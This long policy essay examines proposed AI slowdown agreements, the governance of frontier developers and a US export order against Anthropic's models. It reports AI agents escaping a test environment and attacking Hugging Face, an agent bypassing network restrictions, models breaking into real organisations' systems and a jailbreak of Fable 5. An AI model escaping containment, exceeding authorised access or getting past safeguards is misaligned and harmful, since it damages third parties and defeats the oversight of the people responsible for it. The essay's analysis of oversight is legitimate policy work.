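| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Swings under the 60% rule | Banzhaf index under the 60% rule | Banzhaf index if all must join |
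|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 7 | 28% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 7 | 28% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 1 | 4% | 20% |

Five developers can combine in 32 ways, counting the case where nobody joins, and 11 of these combinations reach 60%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for example, have 64.1% between them and would fall below 60% if any one of them left, so each has a swing in that coalition. SpaceXAI's only swing is in a coalition with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which has 64.2% with SpaceXAI and 54.2% without it. That one swing gives SpaceXAI 4% of the power, although it has 10% of the compute. OpenAI has no more power than Google DeepMind despite having more compute.

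Nobody has a veto under the 60% rule, because any four of the five developers have enough compute. If all five must join, each has a veto, so SpaceXAI has as much power as OpenAI or any other developer, but alone it can only prevent the slowdown. Requiring all five also makes a slowdown much less likely. If every developer tossed a coin to decide whether to join, a slowdown would take effect 34% of the time under the 60% rule and only 3% of the time under the unanimous one.

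The figures are sensitive to small changes. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have a combined 61.5%, just above the threshold, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have 57.8%, just below it. Raising the threshold to 62% or lowering it to 57% doubles SpaceXAI's index to about 8%. Epoch's estimates of the developers' compute are uncertain by much more than these margins.

No such agreement exists, and compute doesn't give anyone a vote. The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed slowing down. It assumes that members keep their promises and leaves out governments, chip makers and the Chinese developers who could continue whatever the five agreed. It also omits how the five depend on one another. SpaceXAI rents compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, so the member with the least voting power could put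 pressure on two stronger ones by declining to renew their contracts.

### Why one developer can't set the pace

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during a test at OpenAI, a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had escaped their test environment and hundreds took part, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

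His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step on its own, and that step lets evaluators check how the company works without slowing it down.

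Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. This is more exact than their summary of the company heads' position, that none of them can slow down alone, which is false if taken literally. They add that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. They also point to the money at stake. By one estimate, Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of those commitments stretch years ahead.

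If only the leading developer delays, the world gets a new capability later by the length of the delay or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader would reach some level of capability in March and its nearest rival in June. If the leader delays by six weeks, the world gets that capability six weeks later. If the leader delays by six months, the world gets it only three months later, because the rival reaches it in June. A delay by a developer that is behind doesn't change when the capability first appears. This assumes that rivals keep to their plans, but they might speed up to take advantage, or slow down if they had been learning from the leader's models.

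Amodei wrote in November that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The website Freedom Bunker also cites his estimate that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (*Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). By these estimates, one American company can delay the frontier by a few months at most, and all of them together by a year at most. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown by American companies would be unlikely to gain that much time unless their lead grew or Chinese developers slowed down too.

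This explains why he wants to slow American developers while restricting China's access to advanced chips. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a larger lead over autocracies would give democracies "breathing room". The two policies are consistent if the restrictions work. But they may make the third step harder, since the Global Times has already described the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

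Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer assigns a value of 4 to racing while its rival slows down, 3 to a joint slowdown, 1 to a joint race and 0 to slowing down alone. Racing is better for it whether the rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). If the rival has the same preferences, both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred a joint slowdown. Now suppose both companies fear the technology enough to value a joint slowdown at 5. Each will then slow down if it is confident that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

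If Anthropic meant its conditional offer in June, it sees the situation as an assurance game, in which each company would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same. The companies would then mainly need a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators would partly provide. If even one important developer prefers to race regardless, checking isn't enough and somebody has to force that developer to comply. In a passage from his September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei says that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

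Companies willing to slow down might break the law by agreeing to do so. American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight warn that a promise to slow development together could count as one. A court would treat a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of antitrust cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Amodei has suggested that the government could mediate, or waive the antitrust rules.

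Others distrust the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the case for it a ruse, and The American Conservative says Amodei's plan would create a cartel that protects Anthropic from newcomers. A joint slowdown would suit established companies whatever their motives, since each could spend less on keeping up. But even if all five developers agreed to one, antitrust law means they would still need the government's consent. Washington therefore comes close to having a veto over a joint slowdown, although it can't stop one company from slowing down by itself.

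### What the delays of 2026 changed

Anthropic held back one of its models, Mythos, from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In May, during the delay, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's capability index. One would expect this if a delay lasts about as long as the lead, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had caught up with Mythos, because Mythos wasn't on general release.

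OpenAI's first delay was shorter. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning and some work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training for deployment, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported at the time. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, so its rivals had very little time to benefit from the delay.

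The second delay was more serious. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

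OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. So customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could choose from several new models.

These companies would probably have released most of these models anyway, because frontier models take months to train and test. The releases show that OpenAI's rivals did not hold back their own models when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but not that they rushed to fill the gap. Astra has no public scores, so it is unknown whether any of their models matched it. If one did, shelving Astra delayed the public's access to that capability by a few weeks at most.

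Shelving a release also may not slow progress much. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company can keep a model off the market and still use it to build the next one. If OpenAI kept to its pause in training, the pause therefore slowed development more than the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

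In its latest delay, Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it needs to. The company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

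Outsiders can't check the dates. But Tech Trenches found an earlier mention of the delay in Anthropic's 26 October filing for its stock market listing. The filing said the company had put off pre-training a model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a sceptic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to see any effect on rivals, because a model that needed to start pre-training in November would probably not have come out until 2027 anyway.

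Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer produces such a model every 120 days and the full wait is added to that cycle, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. At present the rule binds only Anthropic, and its rivals can use their new models to develop the next ones immediately.

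A delay could still have an indirect effect if rivals copied it. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on independent evaluators soon after Amodei made it, which supports Amodei's view that companies follow good examples. But thezvi says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News. Their proposal concerns a later stage of AI and would not delay any model now in training.

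A developer that stops prevents some harm that its rivals wouldn't cause in its place. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, and no other company would have carried it out if OpenAI hadn't run them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Those break-ins added to the harm from OpenAI's agents and would have happened even if OpenAI had paused. A developer that can't control its agents therefore removes that danger by stopping, even if no rival follows. Whether stopping also gives society more time to prepare depends on what its rivals do.

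## Who holds authority inside the companies

Very few of the thousands of people at a frontier developer can order it to stop a training run or hold back a model. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Google's parent company. A foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. But formal power has failed before, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and its largest investor forced the board to reinstate a chief executive it had dismissed days earlier.

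### Who chooses the directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose a chief executive to manage everyone else. Directors tend to put shareholders' financial interests first because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The chief executive normally decides whether to train or release a model. Overruling that decision requires either a specific power to halt models or enough votes to replace the people in charge.

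At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold a majority of shareholder votes. Page and Brin own shares with ten votes each, which give them just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, though they own much less of the company. Similar shares give Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes at Meta. All three companies publish safety frameworks with conditions for releasing a model, but their own managers apply those conditions. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that year.

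xAI started as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but gave up that status in 2024. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, treat Musk's conflicts of interest as a governance problem in their own right. They also discuss making a board committee on security and safety compulsory at AI start-ups.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions on safety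 and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it (official statement in WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust at first chose one of five directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023) and now chooses four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly own one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the other three directors (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

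Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The special share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. The founders' ordinary shares listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company, so most of the founders' voting power comes from the special share.

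| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can halt a release on safety grounds | Main outside investors | Source of compute | Date of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive; the foundation's safety committee | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 | Rents from several cloud companies | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trust chooses four of seven; founders' share decides the other three | Chief executive; board | Amazon and Google, through non-voting shares | Rents, mostly from Amazon and Google | November 2026 (stock market listing) |
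| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Google's management | Alphabet's public shareholders | Google's own chips | 2004 (stock market listing) |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Meta's management | Public shareholders | Mostly its own chips | 2012 (stock market listing) |
| SpaceXAI | Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's management | SpaceX's public shareholders | Mostly its own chips | February 2026 (merger with SpaceX) |

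### Weak points in the trust and the foundation

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the company's trust, and even remove its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and this provision a "failsafe". The required majority rises as the trust gains power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If a change needed 75% of all votes and the founders' special share counted towards it, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about half of the remaining votes, some of which they already have through their ordinary shares.

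Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, but only Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive, remains from that group. The other three current trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, and one seat is empty. The trustees may judge risks well, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

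Investors without votes can still limit what directors feel able to do. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They can't outvote the founders, but they supply most of the company's compute. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

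Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised tens of billions more by listing, so it could afford to delay a model for some months. But if its board held back new models for years, the company would still owe its suppliers money. Several of those suppliers also want Anthropic to grow because they own part of it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of its shares when it listed.

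OpenAI may also go public, in 2027 or sooner. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement because the company's structure was holding down its share price. OpenAI's foundation would then have to defend its powers against investors with a direct financial reason to weaken them.

### November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about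 $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and heard of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Brockman resigned that day. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

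Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and at first their decision took effect. They lost because the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough computing power for them to continue their work. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees would have had to find another company with enough chips. If they hadn't signed the letter threatening to leave, Microsoft would have had two well-known recruits and a large stake in a company still working under new leadership. It's unclear whether either threat would have succeeded alone.

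Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, uses the OpenAI staff revolt to argue that power may lie more with technical staff than with chief executives. The revolt does show that staff can defeat a board, but they used their power to restore a chief executive. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The revolt is therefore poor evidence that staff would act together to stop a dangerous model.

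A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024. OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, it made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, as chair.

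OpenAI also proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The settlement that October kept the nonprofit's power over who runs the company, which had failed in 2023 when the board tried to remove Altman. The safety committee's power over releases may be easier to use because its members can delay a model without dismissing anyone, so staff would have less reason to treat the decision as a choice between the board and Altman.

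The committee seems to have used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign notes that the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

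### What staff have changed

More than 90% of OpenAI's employees supported the 2023 revolt. No protest about safety has had nearly as much support. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, had more than 1,100 signatures when it launched in July 2026. If all the signatories worked for the five developers with the most compute, and those companies had about 6,250 employees each, the signatories would be about 3.5% of the staff.

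Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* two months later, and Altman agreed with it. The letter may have encouraged them by showing that some of their own staff would support a slower pace. But Amodei gave other reasons, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed.

A few days before that essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He said the companies were "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, stayed but put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their warnings are more credible because both men knew the work firsthand. Anthropic delayed its next training run later that autumn, but no public evidence connects the delay to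 either of them.

Earlier resignations had mixed results. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put his shares at risk. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements. The concession Kokotajlo helped to win affected what people could say about OpenAI, but not how it built its models.

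Former employees achieved more when they appealed to officials who could block the company's plans. In 2025 a group of them joined an open letter asking two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, as Fortune reported. OpenAI acknowledges in *Built to benefit everyone* that it made several changes after discussions with both offices. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. Other nonprofits and labour groups had also lobbied, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit.

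The Brookings commentary argues that staff also have influence in less visible ways. They choose what to test, which problems to work on first and whom to hire, and they can make these choices much faster than a government can pass a law. The commentary admits that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, that leaders control the budgets, and that people who resign in protest are often replaced by others with similar ideas. To give staff a say without their having to threaten to leave, it suggests letting them elect a director or form a works council, an elected body that management must consult.

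Many employees also own shares. When Anthropic listed, it barred most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. An employee whose public warning lowers the share price could lose a lot of money. Some will speak anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but such arrangements make a mass protest less likely.

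### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test of whether anyone really controls a developer's decisions. It requires an identifiable person who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what happened while that is still possible. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act, and someone outside the company must be able to do more than warn. A satisfactory answer includes a name, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt the proposals.

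At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision on a model's safeguards, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the board reverse that decision. Kolter is a named person who can challenge a release, and his committee's two formal delays are some evidence that he can stop one. The delays would be stronger evidence if OpenAI published their dates and the reasons for them.

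This helps little if nobody recognises the problem, as the Hugging Face attack shows. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The monitors OpenAI uses to read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

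It is unclear whether anybody told Kolter's committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Their power to halt releases may also have been irrelevant, since the attack came from an internal test of unreleased models. OpenAI has not explained which internal decisions fall under "safety and security" and therefore need the committee's approval. Shutting down the agents could not undo the theft of Hugging Face's credentials and private code.

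The outside check on OpenAI is weak too. The attorneys general receive notice of major governance changes and meet the company's leaders, but the agreements leave the power to halt a model with the foundation. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI until late October to name a second. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a large OpenAI customer.

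Anthropic's 2024 safety policy gave the decision on a model's safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by Jared Kaplan. Both men are co-founders with a vote on the special share. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board now has a safety and risk committee made up of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

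The trust has no direct power over a model. If the trustees opposed a release planned for next week, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people willing to overrule Amodei. Anthropic expects the board to make the important decisions and the trust to concentrate on long-range risks. This arrangement could work for a slow disagreement about the company's direction but would be much less useful in an emergency.

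Anthropic has delayed models more than once, so it can stop its own work. But Amodei supported those delays, and there is no public case of the board or the trust overruling him. When the company listed, he promised that it would pace training and deployment and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Under the test, the promise would count for more if Anthropic named someone who could enforce it against Amodei. Anthropic was also slow to detect its own models' break-ins, finding them only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure.

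Neither company has given an outsider the power to stop a model. Both have promised to give independent evaluators access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and that the bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. They want a similar supervisor for AI, who could stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

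Such a power can be used too little or too much. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and years of concerns about it, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who fears blame may instead stop too much, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not only by its outcome. That would reduce the incentive to stop too much, but someone would still have to decide what was reasonable.

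### How many people have authority

About thirty people have formal authority over models at the five developers. OpenAI has ten directors, if none has left since it added two in July. Anthropic has sixteen people, because Dario and Daniela Amodei each appear twice among its seven directors, seven founders and four trustees. Google's four are Page, Brin, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Zuckerberg and Musk bring the total to 32. This count excludes the other directors at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX because the founders there have enough votes to replace them.

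Only six of the 32 run one of these companies or its AI lab from day to day: Altman, Dario Amodei, Pichai, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk. Tristan Harris's "six people" is a fair count of those who normally decide whether to go ahead. The count fits Meta and SpaceX best, because nobody else there has the votes to overrule the chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, other people can delay a model or replace the chief executive, at least on paper.

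A few hundred employees can matter too, but only if they act together and have another employer to move to. In 2023, about 700 people made up nearly all of OpenAI's staff. By March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 employees, and the same share would be about 4,100 people. They would need an employer with enough spare chips for their work, and most of the companies that could provide those chips are OpenAI's competitors or suppliers.

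## What governments can make developers do

On 12 June 2026 the United States government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours nobody in the world could use the company's two newest models. Very few people inside a frontier developer could cut off access like that. But governments have been far less successful at finding out what happens during training, or at forcing developers to do things they have refused to do.

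Governments can ban or delay a product, inspect a company, supply or withhold chips, and buy a company's models or choose a competitor's. The table shows the main cases up to early December 2026.

| Power | Case | Was compliance compulsory? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid and delay | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Anthropic withdrew both models, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July |
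| Forbid | EU ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, December 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Inspect | EU requests for information, August and October 2026 | Depends on the type of request | The Commission had announced no breach by mid-October |
| Inspect | US executive order on early access to models, June 2026 | No | Anthropic promised more access after the Fable order |
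| Withhold chips | US export controls on China, since 2022 | Yes | Chinese developers have much less compute but are only months behind |
| Buy | Pentagon dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | No | Anthropic kept its terms and went to court |
| Ask for promises | White House accord, September 2026 | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

### How Washington switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was meant for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

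The American government then learned of a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write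 the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government does not seem to have published evidence against it.

In a letter, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

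Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners got them (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The Fable letter, by contrast, used a different law to require a licence for one company's models.

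### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

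Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the order poorly matched one of the two provisions Commerce cited. That provision covers military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Commerce did not say which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

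A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a question gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works.

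The government could reply that a model's answers do reveal something about it, since a rival can train its own model on enough of them. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why giving that person a model's answers should be an export just because the answers could be used to copy the model.

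Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. The export-control rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so they might cover a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That theory supports controlling some of Fable's answers much better than it supports banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

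Anthropic complied without going to court. War on the Rocks reports that the first legal challenge came on 23 June from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An order of doubtful legality can therefore still work, because if the company obeys at once, its customers lose access long before a judge is likely to rule.

### What the order changed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both models in a letter (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols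 for its current and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable returned almost unchanged. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. If Anthropic is right that many other models could do the same work, the change added little security.

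The export order probably had more effect on Anthropic's relations with the government. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute. Some of this extended nearly two years of joint testing, so Anthropic might have agreed to it anyway. But the export order gave it a strong reason to offer early access, which the executive order had made voluntary. Anthropic made the promises after the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that investors would have worried about a company whose products the government could switch off.

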